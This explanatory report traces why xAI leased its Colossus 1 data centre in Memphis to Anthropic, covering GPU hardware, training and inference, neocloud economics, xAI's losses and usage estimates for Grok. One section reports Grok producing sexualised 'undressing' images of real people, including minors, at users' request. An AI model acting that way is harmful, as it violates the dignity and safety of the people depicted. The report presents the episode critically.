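# How xAI went from training Grok on Colossus 1 to renting out computing power

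## What xAI, Grok, Colossus 1 and a neocloud are

On 6 May 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, use all of Colossus 1, a very large AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which was part of SpaceX by then, had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, a competitor of Claude. AI companies seldom provide computing power to rivals. Axios noted in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* that Musk had gone from calling Anthropic "evil" to doing business with it in three months.

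### xAI and Grok

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. Grok is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then write text in reply to a request. The newer versions also make images, short videos and speech. Most people use Grok as a chatbot, in its own app and website or inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Heavier users can pay for a subscription, and software developers can pay to build Grok into their own products.

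Musk presents Grok as a "truth-seeking" AI. A more concrete selling point is its live access to X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an amended prospectus the company filed on 1 June before selling shares to the public, reports that X carries about 350 million posts a day. At the time, Grok 4 was the current version and xAI was working on Grok 5.

xAI acquired the parent company of X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026, so anyone who buys them now gets a stake in Grok, X and the data centres as well as the rocket business. Because Musk controlled all three businesses throughout, SpaceX restated its past accounts as if they had always been one company. Outsiders can therefore follow the AI business back to 2023, but only as an "AI segment" that combines Grok, X and the data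 centres.

xAI and SpaceXAI both refer to the group that builds Grok. On the day of the Anthropic deal, Musk announced that xAI would be "dissolved" into SpaceX and rebranded SpaceXAI, but he did not elaborate (CGTN, 2026). The company's announcement of the deal already used the new name, while the June prospectus still used the old one.

### The building, the chips and the power

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory in an industrial part of southwest Memphis. The research group Epoch AI pieced together the site's history from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and reports that 100,000 chips were running by 2 September.

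That is 131 days. xAI's figure for the first cluster is 122 days, which looks credible against the satellite dates. SpaceX compares it with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison somewhat overstates xAI's advantage, since the benchmark is for a greenfield site (bare land) and xAI started with a factory shell, but the build was still very fast.

The chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed them to draw video-game images, which means doing the same simple arithmetic on a great many pixels at once. Neural networks, the kind of program behind Grok and Claude, need much the same arithmetic. Nvidia makes all the GPUs in Colossus 1, and xAI installed them in stages. Epoch AI measures the total in "H100 equivalents", with Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit:

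| Date | What was running | H100 equivalents | Power for computing | Estimated cost to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | First H100s | 25,000 | 35 MW | $1.3 billion |
| 2 September 2024 | More H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| 17 February 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| 22 July 2025 | A further 30,000 chips in GB200 systems | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |

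xAI has described the second stage as quicker than this. The trade publication Data Center Frontier, in *xAI's AI Factories*, relays the company's statement that it doubled the cluster in roughly 92 days, which would put 200,000 GPUs in Memphis by early December 2024. Epoch AI has them online in February 2025. Perhaps the company was counting chips on the floor and Epoch AI chips at work.

The H200 is an H100 with more memory. The GB200 pairs GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, with a conventional processor. The 30,000 Blackwell GPUs are about 13% of the chips in the building but, by Epoch AI's figures, provide 28% of its computing power. They also use around 40% less electricity for the same amount of computing. Within a year of the opening, most of the chips in Colossus 1 were a generation behind the best ones, and anyone who hopes to rent out GPUs has to plan for them to become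 outdated that quickly.

Published figures for the total size of Colossus 1 differ slightly. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gives "over 220,000" GPUs. Anthropic gives the same number and adds a capacity of more than 300 megawatts. Epoch AI considers its own figures of 230,000 GPUs and 340 megawatts roughly consistent with both.

Electricity was harder to get than the building. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public utility, approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts, as Data Center Frontier reported in *The Colossus Supercomputer*, but the first 100,000 chips alone needed about 139 megawatts. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines on the site. According to CGTN, it installed dozens and maintained that it didn't need federal permits because their use was temporary; civil rights groups protested that the turbines worsened air pollution around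 Memphis. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated Colossus 1's rented turbines at about 240 megawatts.

Colossus 1 has since come to rely more on the grid. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists 300 megawatts of grid power for the site, along with 12 turbines (about 198 megawatts in total) and 119 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of a shipping container. SpaceX says the site now buys from the grid when it can and uses turbines and batteries when the utility cuts supply.

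xAI's second complex, Colossus 2, straddles the state line between Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. Together the two provided about one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computing at the end of March 2026, of which Colossus 1 was roughly a third. By the time of the lease xAI had already moved Grok's training to Colossus 2. Musk gave this as his reason for being willing to let Colossus 1 go, in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

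### Training, inference and why labs hoard compute

AI companies use GPUs for two jobs, the first of which is training. A new model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that are useless at first. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and software measures the error and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The GPUs must constantly exchange results while they work, which is why xAI wanted so many of them in one building on one fast network.

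Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the GPUs compute an answer to a user's request one token at a time. Requests are mostly independent of each other, so a company can spread inference over many separate machines, often including older ones. A company pays the large cost of training before it has anything to sell. The cost of inference rises with the number of users and how much each of them asks for.

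"Compute" means the processing capacity used for both training and inference, and a lab can nearly always find a use for more of it. Extra GPUs allow a larger training run or more experiments. They can also improve the answers of existing models, because the "reasoning" models that labs have sold since 2024 do better when they spend longer computing a reply. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it expects the companies that divide compute most efficiently between training and inference to be "best positioned to win the AI race".

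Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei said in remarks that Axios reported. The company ran short of computing power and had to impose usage limits that frustrated its customers. The shortage went beyond Anthropic. Contrary Research (2026) judged that compute, rather than the ability of the models, had become the main bottleneck in serving demand for AI.

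New capacity is also slow to arrive. For instance, part of the supply that Anthropic has agreed with Google and the chip designer Broadcom only begins to come online in 2027. A lab that rents out a working data centre may not be able to replace it for a year or two, and if the tenant is a competitor, the competitor's product improves in the meantime. A lab would therefore naturally keep every GPU, including some that are idle today.

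But SpaceX also told investors that it intended to sell compute to "a limited number of third party customers". Both positions make sense for a company with more GPUs than its own models need, as xAI had by the spring of 2026.

### How a neocloud earns money

A cloud company owns computers and rents them out over the internet. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services, sell storage, databases and hundreds of other services besides raw processing. A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI. CoreWeave and Nebius are among the best known. Many neoclouds began in cryptocurrency mining or computer graphics rendering, according to Converge Digest's *Defining the NeoCloud Era*. They have raised tens of billions of dollars in shares and loans to buy GPUs and secure power and space. Contrary Research mentions unlikely newcomers such as the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer.

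A neocloud raises money, buys GPUs, installs them somewhere with enough electricity and charges customers a fee, often monthly, to use them. It has a limited number of years to earn back the purchase price, because customers pay less for old chips as newer ones come out.

Judging whether this makes a profit requires three accounting terms. Capital expenditure is money spent on things that last for years, such as chips and buildings. Accountants deduct that spending from profit gradually, over the years they expect the asset to be useful, and each year's share is called depreciation. Operating income is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, but before interest and tax.

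Suppose a company buys $600 million of GPUs and expects them to last six years. Its capital expenditure is $600 million, all of it in the first year, and its depreciation is $100 million a year. It rents the GPUs out for $15 million a month, or $180 million a year, and spends $60 million a year on electricity, staff and premises. Operating income is then:

180 − 60 − 100 = $20 million a year

Now suppose that the GPUs turn out to be worth renting for only four years. Depreciation should have been $150 million a year, and the sum becomes:

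180 − 60 − 150 = −$30 million a year

Shortening the chips' assumed useful life turns a modest profit into a loss, even though the rent, the running costs and the chips themselves stay the same. This is a current concern in the industry. The analyst firm Creative Strategies, in *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models*, describes a "hidden fault line" between six-year depreciation schedules and chips with an economic life of three to four years.

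If the company had borrowed the whole $600 million at 5%, it would owe $30 million a year in interest, which is more than its operating income even in the six-year case.

Real margins are similar to these. *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*, by the consultancy McKinsey, calculates the margins on a single Blackwell GPU over five years, assuming no debt. About 62 cents of each dollar of rent remain after running costs, but only 8 cents after depreciation as well. McKinsey also found that returns flatten out if customers use less than 80% of the capacity or if rental prices slip a little. Companies often prefer to report the larger number, known as EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation; amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for intangible assets). EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which is the biggest cost for a business that rents out chips.

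SpaceX cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that processors and other critical computing equipment typically make up about 70% of the capital cost of AI infrastructure, and construction the rest. Applied to Epoch AI's $12.9 billion figure for Colossus 1, that share would be roughly $9 billion of hardware with a working life of a few years. This is a crude estimate, since xAI built more cheaply than most.

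xAI also came to the rental business from the opposite direction to a neocloud. A neocloud decides whether to buy GPUs by asking what rent they will bring. xAI had bought its GPUs for Grok, and the money was gone whether or not a tenant appeared. In the six-year example, an owner whose GPUs stand idle still records $100 million of depreciation every year. Letting them brings in $180 million of rent for at most $60 million of extra running costs, so the owner is at least $120 million a year better off than with an empty building, and this holds even if the chips last only four years and the purchase never pays for itself.

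## 2025 to April 2026: heavy losses and a data centre xAI could spare

The AI segment lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and three in the first quarter of 2026. The June prospectus from SpaceX contains these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,620 | 3,201 | 727 | 818 |
| Research and development | 1,176 | 5,064 | 908 | 2,379 |
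| Operating loss | 1,561 | 6,355 | 936 | 2,469 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 347 | −1,237 | −112 | −609 |
| Capital expenditure | 5,633 | 12,727 | 2,567 | 7,723 |

(SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA leaves out staff pay in shares and restructuring costs as well as depreciation.)

Profits from the rest of SpaceX did not cover this loss. The segment that includes SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.423 billion in 2025, almost $2 billion less than the AI segment lost. The AI segment also accounted for 61% of the company's capital expenditure that year and 76% in the first quarter of 2026.

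Most of the extra loss came from research and development, where SpaceX records the cost of training Grok. Research and development costs rose by $3,888 million in 2025. GPU depreciation accounts for $1,673 million of the increase, infrastructure and cloud computing for $1,440 million, and pay and overheads for the remaining $775 million.

Depreciation was set to rise further. The segment spent $20.4 billion on long-lived assets in the 15 months to March 2026. If all of those assets lasted six years, their depreciation would come to about $3.4 billion a year once they were in use, more than the segment's entire revenue in 2025.

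Operating income excludes interest, which xAI also had to pay. In June 2025 it borrowed $5 billion at about 12.5%, which comes to roughly $625 million a year in interest. In November an xAI subsidiary sold some AI equipment and leased it back, a deal that SpaceX records as about $4.5 billion of debt. These costs gave xAI good reason to rent out any hardware it could spare.

### How much of the revenue came from Grok

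Most of the AI segment's revenue comes from advertising on X, which has little to do with AI. In *SpaceX Update*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, Granda (2026) calculated that the segment brought in 17.1% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, but only 6.7% without advertising. SpaceX's total revenue was $18,674 million, which implies that the segment earned about $1.95 billion from advertising and $1.25 billion from everything else.

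"Everything else" includes subscriptions to X and Grok, fees for licensing X's data, and payments from developers who build on Grok. SpaceX does not report Grok's revenue separately, but its figures allow a rough upper limit. X generated substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2024. Non-advertising revenue then grew by $465 million in 2025, of which $88 million came from data licensing. Grok therefore probably earned no more than about $380 million in 2025, unless revenue from X subscriptions fell. Research and development that year cost 13 times as much.

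The segment's revenue grew by 12.5% in the first quarter of 2026, but its subscription business grew faster. Revenue from Grok and X subscriptions was $177 million higher than a year earlier, while advertising revenue fell by $100 million. SpaceX attributes the fall to a rebuild of X's advertising system, which briefly disrupted sales.

Earlier estimates of xAI's revenue also need care. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed that most of the revenue came from X, which paid xAI to answer users' questions and run other features. They described this as money going from Musk's "right pocket to his left pocket". Such payments should cancel out in SpaceX's combined accounts, because X and xAI belong to the same segment.

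### The building of Colossus 2

xAI started on Colossus 2 while it was still adding chips to Colossus 1. On 7 March 2025 it bought a warehouse of one million square feet in Memphis, along with two neighbouring sites. By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could count 119 chillers there, or about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for some 110,000 Blackwell GPUs. They estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much. SpaceX states that the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days to bring online, a month less than at Colossus 1.

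Memphis residents had objected to the turbines at Colossus 1, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that the new site would have none in the city. xAI instead bought a disused power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators allowed it to run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. By September, seven 35-megawatt turbines were running there.

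Money was the main uncertainty. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of Colossus 2 in the tens of billions of dollars, and pointed out that xAI had secured an allocation of Nvidia chips but still had to raise the cash to pay for them. It evidently raised the cash, since capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026 was three times that of a year earlier, mostly because of the new data centres.

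By the end of that quarter, Colossus 2 was already about twice as large as Colossus 1. SpaceX planned to add another 400 megawatts and train Grok 5 there.

The one gigawatt SpaceX reports for the two complexes together measures what xAI had installed. SpaceX calculates it by multiplying the number of GPUs by the power each can draw, and warns that it does not represent actual consumption or use.

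### Why xAI did not train on both

Musk explained the lease by saying that Grok's training had already moved to Colossus 2. Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, also concluded in May that xAI had moved all its core training and was treating Colossus 1 as a retired first-generation asset, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

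But the move to a new building doesn't explain why the old one was free, because xAI could have trained on both at once. It seems to have intended to. SpaceX describes itself as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one whose GPUs can all work on a single job as if they were one machine. xAI had a gigawatt only if Colossus 1 was included, according to SpaceX's figures.

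A report by Bloomberg suggests what went wrong. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that Musk's company had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses. Colossus 1 is more than ten miles from the other two, and the connection suffered from delays and from ageing network equipment. (Ludlow calls the newer campuses Colossus 2 and 3. They are probably the Memphis and Southaven sites that SpaceX counts together as Colossus 2.)

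The chips were also a problem. Colossus 1 has a mix of H100s, H200s and Blackwell GPUs, along with some older processors, according to Ludlow's sources. The newer campuses have mostly Blackwell GPUs. The sources said SpaceX decided it would gain more by renting out Colossus 1 than by continuing to work on its engineering problems.

Both difficulties come from the way a training run proceeds. In simplified form, each step goes like this:

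1. Software divides a batch of text among the GPUs. Each GPU, or small group of GPUs, has its own copy of the model.
2. Each one works out how the parameters should change to predict its share of the text better.
3. All of them exchange their proposed changes and take the average.
4. Every copy of the model applies the same average, and the next step begins.

No GPU can go on to the next step until the slowest one has finished and the exchange is complete. Roughly, then:

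time per step = computing time of the slowest GPU + time to exchange results

Engineers can overlap the two to some extent, but a delay in either tends to hold up every chip in the cluster.

Colossus 1 mixes GPUs of different speeds. By Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell GPU there does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100. If every GPU gets an equal share of the training text and an H100 needs ten seconds for its share, a Blackwell finishes in four seconds and sits idle for six. All 230,000 GPUs then work at the speed of an H100, so the data centre delivers the equivalent of 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of 17%.

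The loss is much worse if xAI joins Colossus 1 to a large cluster of newer chips. Suppose Colossus 2 had 300,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to 750,000 H100s. If Colossus 1 were attached and every GPU got an equal share of the work, all 530,000 GPUs would run at the speed of an H100. The combined machine would be almost 30% slower than Colossus 2 alone, despite having 230,000 more chips.

One way around this is to give the faster chips more of the text, so that all the chips finish at about the same time. This is much more complicated than training on identical chips, because engineers have to tune the software for chips with different speeds and amounts of memory, and keep the shares balanced throughout the run.

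Even identical chips have occasional delays, and these matter more as a cluster grows. If each GPU has a one in 100,000 chance of a delay during any given step, about 1% of steps will have a delay somewhere in a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, compared with 86% in a cluster of 200,000.

Light takes only about 80 microseconds to cross ten miles of optical fibre, but that is over a hundred times longer than it takes to cross a large hall, and the delay adds up if the GPUs exchange many messages in sequence. The volume of data can be a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters produces a trillion proposed changes at each training step, or 16 terabits at two bytes each. A link that carries 1.6 terabits a second takes ten seconds to send them, and a link with ten times the capacity takes one. If the computing takes ten seconds and none of the exchange overlaps with it, the GPUs on the slower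 link spend half their time waiting.

These numbers are illustrations. Ludlow's sources gave no measurements of the delays, and SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Training across several sites is possible, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues singled out Google as the best at it. In September 2025, when Colossus 1 already had its mixture of chips, the same analysts described it as the largest fully operational single cluster in the world. xAI did train Grok on Colossus 1, so the Tom's Hardware headline that it "couldn't be used to train Grok" goes too far. The problem Ludlow describes is mainly the difficulty of making Colossus 1 part of a larger system.

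### How much of its computing power xAI used

Before the lease, The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI was using about 11% of the potential of its roughly 500,000 GPUs, a figure that has become well known. It cited a person who had seen an internal memo. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, says xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, wrote the memo.

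The 11% is a measure called model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that GPUs do.) It compares the arithmetic that a model strictly requires with the most that the chips could do in the same time:

MFU = useful operations per second ÷ maximum possible operations per second

No lab comes close to 100% utilization. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%, but called 11% appallingly low. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. Low utilization is expensive because a training run that takes 30 days at 40% takes 109 days at 11% on the same chips.

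A GPU that is waiting for data from other GPUs adds nothing to the useful operations, but it is still occupied and nobody else can use it, so this figure does not mean that 89% of the GPUs were switched off. MFU can also be low because researchers run an experiment and then stop to study the results before starting another, which is why The Information describes training as "bursty". As Axios noted, nobody outside xAI could tell how much of the shortfall came from a lack of demand and how much from inefficiency.

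The memo's 11% figure applies to a fleet about twice the size of Colossus 1, although Tom's Hardware applies it to Colossus 1 in particular and attributes it to the mixed chips. Even if the 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 did no useful work, the other 270,000 would have to average only about 20% for the fleet to reach 11%, which is still half of what competitors manage. The mixed chips cannot account for the gap either, because a loss of 17% would only lower a respectable 40% to 33%.

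xAI therefore seems to have had a wider problem with its software and networks. Musk had said as much about the company as a whole. In March 2026, in a post quoted in Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from its foundations. SpaceX's pitch to investors was more flattering: it claimed "a meaningful efficiency advantage" from designing its models and data centres together.

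A lab that gets little work out of each GPU needs more of them, so xAI's MFU of 11% was a reason to keep Colossus 1. But it also meant that xAI could gain more from fixing its software than from keeping the data centre. Raising MFU from 11% to 22% on the GPUs at Colossus 2 would more than make up for the loss of Colossus 1.

### Too few users

A third explanation is that Grok didn't need the computing power. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 "ended up with capacity that Grok's user base never grew into". He added that Musk has a history of building more infrastructure than his products need. Measured AI draws a similar conclusion from the lease, arguing that a developer whose own models filled such a large machine would have little left to rent out.

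The technical problems make this explanation more convincing. Slow links to another campus and a mixture of chips badly hamper a training run across several sites, but they matter much less for inference, because the operator can serve each request from a small group of identical chips. Anthropic wanted the building largely to serve its existing users. If Grok had had more users than Colossus 2 could handle, xAI could have served the rest from Colossus 1.

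xAI had surplus capacity as well as technical trouble, so Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, seems mistaken to present the Bloomberg report as showing that it had only technical trouble. Ludlow also describes Colossus 1 as infrastructure that "was not being fully utilized internally".

Weak demand from users also doesn't fully explain the spare capacity, because labs need GPUs for other work too. xAI could have given Colossus 1 to its researchers for smaller experiments that fit inside one building. Its research spending on cloud computing and data-centre infrastructure was $301 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If much of that went to outside cloud companies, xAI was renting computing power while some of its own stood unused. The decision to lease the whole building suggests that xAI expected the rent to be worth more than extra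 experiments, at a time when the AI segment was losing about $27 million a day.

The three explanations fit together quite well. xAI moved training to Colossus 2 because the chips there were newer and more uniform. It could not easily connect Colossus 1 to the newer buildings, so it left Colossus 1 out of its largest training runs. Grok also had too few users to fill Colossus 1 with inference. Only the shortage of users explains why xAI had no other urgent use for Colossus 1, so that explanation is the most informative about Grok. But it is an outsider's inference, whereas Ludlow had sources who knew about the decision.

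Musk's explanation presents the lease as a by-product of progress, which was convenient a month before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Mirae Asset, which SpaceX's prospectus lists among the banks managing the share sale, similarly said that an awkward old machine was being put to better use. The motives of Ludlow's anonymous sources are harder to guess. Blaming cables and chips reflects better on Grok and its developers than blaming a lack of customers, but it reflects badly on those who built Colossus 1 in such a hurry. Rolfes had no obvious stake in the matter, but also no obvious access to xAI's internal figures.

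Whichever explanation is correct, SpaceX also had an accounting reason to find a tenant before the share sale. When a company no longer expects an asset to earn back its recorded value, it has to take a write-down, which means reducing that value and reporting the difference as a loss. Axios pointed out that the lease would let Musk avoid a write-down of several billion dollars on unused chips just before investors looked at the accounts.

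## January to May 2026: what the measures of Grok's popularity showed

Public figures allow a partial check of Harrison Rolfes's view that Grok never had enough users to fill Colossus 1. Several research firms estimated how many people downloaded, opened or paid for Grok, and most of the figures for downloads and daily use fell between January and the lease in May. But SpaceX's count of Grok users rose by almost a third between December and March. The estimates and SpaceX's count can both be right because they measure different things on different dates.

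### Growth up to January

The research firm Apptopia estimates the daily active users of each leading chatbot app in the United States, meaning the number of people who open it on a given day. Kantrowitz (2026) used these estimates in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* to report that Grok's share rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026. Only ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had larger shares.

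The starting point was low because Grok's app was new. Its first full quarter was the first quarter of 2025, according to Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026). But the market was also expanding. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, a monthly brief from Apptopia, put the growth of the whole chatbot app market at 152% over the same year. If that figure describes daily users in the US, Grok's own daily users multiplied by about 24:

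(15.2% × 2.52) ÷ 1.6% ≈ 24

ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3% over the year, but by the same arithmetic its daily users increased by about 65%. A fall in Grok's share therefore does not by itself mean that Grok was losing users.

The shares also depend on which apps are compared. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) also used Apptopia data, but gave Grok 17.8% in January 2026, 14% in December 2025 and 1.9% in January 2025, while Kantrowitz gives 15.2%, 12.0% and 1.6%. Both sets of figures show the same trend, but Reuters' are each about a sixth higher, as one would expect if its comparison left out an app or two.

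Grok looks less popular in a Pew Research Center survey. In February 2026, 8% of US adults said they ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude, according to *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). That is between five and six ChatGPT users for every Grok user, while Apptopia's data showed about three. One possible reason is that Pew counted anyone who ever used a chatbot, while daily figures give more weight to frequent users.

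Grok's users were becoming more committed. The average time they spent in the app rose from under 14 minutes a day in August 2025 to nearly 22 in February 2026, according to the March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The proportion who stopped using it, known as churn, fell by seven percentage points to about 36%.

### The image scandal and the January peak

In late December 2025, X users began tagging Grok under photographs of people and asking it to undress them digitally. Molla reports in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that Genevieve Oh, a social media and deepfake researcher, found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The people in the images included minors.

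The practice soon led to investigations in Europe, India, Malaysia and the UK, according to LexisNexis's *How Grok pushed deepfake "nudification" mainstream* (2026). *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, announced that three US senators had asked the companies to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Meanwhile, Grok was climbing both stores' rankings. Kantrowitz reported that its daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly a million in early January.

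Estimates for the whole month vary widely:

- The research firm AppMagic put Grok's January downloads at more than 20 million. The Wall Street Journal published this figure on 11 May, in an article reposted by Low (2026), in *Grok AI Lags So Far Behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini*.
- Similarweb, which estimates both app use and web traffic, put them at about 16 million, up from about 11 million in December, according to Mordi (2026).
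- Appfigures counted 7 million on Apple's store alone, enough for ninth place there, as Ariel (2026), in *Another Billion Dollar Month*, reported.

The timing strongly suggests that the scandal increased downloads, although it can't show whether the new users wanted to make such images or had heard of Grok for the first time. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row in Similarweb's data, and ChatGPT also had its most downloads ever that month, 56 million by Appfigures' estimate.

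The company then limited access to the undressing feature, and X restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users. Social Media Today suggested that the paywall had put people off. AppMagic estimated that monthly downloads had fallen to 8.3 million by April, nearly 60% below the peak.

The end of the scandal doesn't seem to explain the whole decline, because April's downloads, which averaged about 277,000 a day, also look low compared with the months before the peak. Apptopia had Grok at around 500,000 a day in late December, and Similarweb's December total works out at about 355,000 a day. Comparing different firms' estimates is risky, but AppMagic's figure for January was higher than Similarweb's, so its figure for December was probably not much lower than Similarweb's.

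### Daily use from March

Daily use held up longer than downloads. Grok still had 15.3% of daily US chatbot-app users in February, by Apptopia's count, and its share did not fall until March, when it dropped to 13.5%. Apptopia's April brief called this perhaps "the first sign of a plateau".

Grok's share fell by 12% that month, but the market grew by 5%, so the number of people who opened Grok each day fell by about 7%. The rest of the drop in share came from the growth of other chatbots, especially Claude. Claude's share rose from roughly 4% in February to 10% in March and 13.1% in April, according to Apptopia's May edition.

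Similarweb's worldwide estimates show a steeper fall in April. Aaj News published them in *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026), on the day of the lease:

| Daily average, worldwide (millions) | March 2026 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok app users | 13.9 | 12.2 | −12% |
| Claude app users | 16 | 23 | +44% |
| Gemini app users | 12.4 | 14.8 | +19% |
| Grok website visits | 10.5 | 9.3 | −11% |
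| Claude website visits | 19.8 | 27.5 | +39% |
| Gemini website visits | 83.7 | 92.1 | +10% |

In January, Grok was second to ChatGPT in daily app users. By April it had fallen to fifth, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Even when Grok was second, it was far behind ChatGPT. In April, ChatGPT had 244.9 million daily app users, 20 times as many as Grok.

Similarweb estimated that Grok's daily app users in the United States fell from 1.4 million in March to 1.1 million. Apptopia's data support the March figure. DeepSeek's 114,000 daily users made up about 1% of the US market that month, which implies a market of around 11 million people, about 1.5 million of them using Grok daily.

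The two firms disagree much more about the rest of the world. Similarweb put Gemini's app slightly behind Grok's in March, whereas Apptopia gave Gemini a quarter of the world's daily users in February and Grok 6%. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, and the firms may differ in how much of that use they count. Grok's drop from second place to fifth is therefore less certain than the fall in its own user numbers.

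Why people used Grok less is also unclear. Aaj News mentions reports of product changes, subscription limits and internal problems at xAI. Competition from Claude may have contributed too. According to Apptopia's June edition, 11.1% of Grok's US users also used Claude in May, up from about 4% in January, though this doesn't show that they switched.

Even after these losses, Grok's app had 83.5% more daily users in April 2026 than in April 2025, and its website had 42.4% more visits. The website's share of chatbot web traffic stayed at around 3% over twelve months, according to The Decoder in *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026), so it was growing roughly as fast as the market.

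The decline in daily app use continued after the lease. Apptopia's July edition put Grok's US share at 10.6% in May and 8.7% in June, although Apptopia had by then added Meta AI to the comparison, which reduces every other app's share.

### Paying users and business customers

Few people paid for Grok even when it was growing. In a Recon Analytics survey of more than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI, 0.174% said in the second quarter of 2026 that they paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. More than 6% paid for ChatGPT.

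The Next Web's article *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story* (2026) describes Grok's rate as a fifth of ChatGPT's, but by the percentages it quotes, Grok's rate is less than a thirtieth of ChatGPT's.

The sample included about 450 payers, so chance could shift the result by roughly 9% in either direction. That is far more than the difference between 0.173% and 0.174%, but the survey would still have picked up a large increase. The figure is also limited because the Journal published it less than halfway through the quarter, and because people who get Grok as part of an X subscription may not think of themselves as paying for it.

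SpaceX's revenue from Grok and X subscriptions rose in early 2026. Subscribers abroad, more expensive plans or growth in X's own subscriptions could explain the increase even if the share of Americans who pay for Grok did not rise.

Business use grew slightly. In March, Enterprise Technology Research asked about 500 people which AI models their company was using and planned to keep using:

| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
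|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21% | 48% |
| Gemini | 27% | 40% |
| Grok | 4% | 7% |

Grok's 7% represents about 35 people. If the 2025 survey was a similar size, the increase from 4% is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Erik Bradley, the firm's research director, described Grok as barely growing in large organisations. The question covers only whether a company uses a model at all, so a company with a few Grok users counts the same as one that runs its business on Grok.

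In September 2025, xAI agreed to offer Grok to US federal agencies for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. By May 2026 few had taken it up, according to a Reuters report that The Next Web summarised. The advocacy group Public Citizen had twice petitioned the government to suspend its use of Grok, citing inaccurate, racist and antisemitic answers.

In court in late April, Musk called xAI "the smallest of the AI companies". He was suing OpenAI at the time, so it may have suited him to appear a minor competitor.

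### Why SpaceX's count rose

SpaceX reported in its June prospectus that 117 million people used Grok's AI features in the month to 31 March 2026, up 31% from 89 million in the month to 31 December 2025. They are included in the total number of people who used Grok or X at least once in the month, which rose from 520 million to 550 million.

SpaceX's count differs from the outside estimates mainly in that it includes people who use Grok inside X. Similarweb estimated that Grok's app had about 47 million monthly users in December, just over half of SpaceX's 89 million. If both figures are accurate, around 42 million people used Grok only on its website or inside X.

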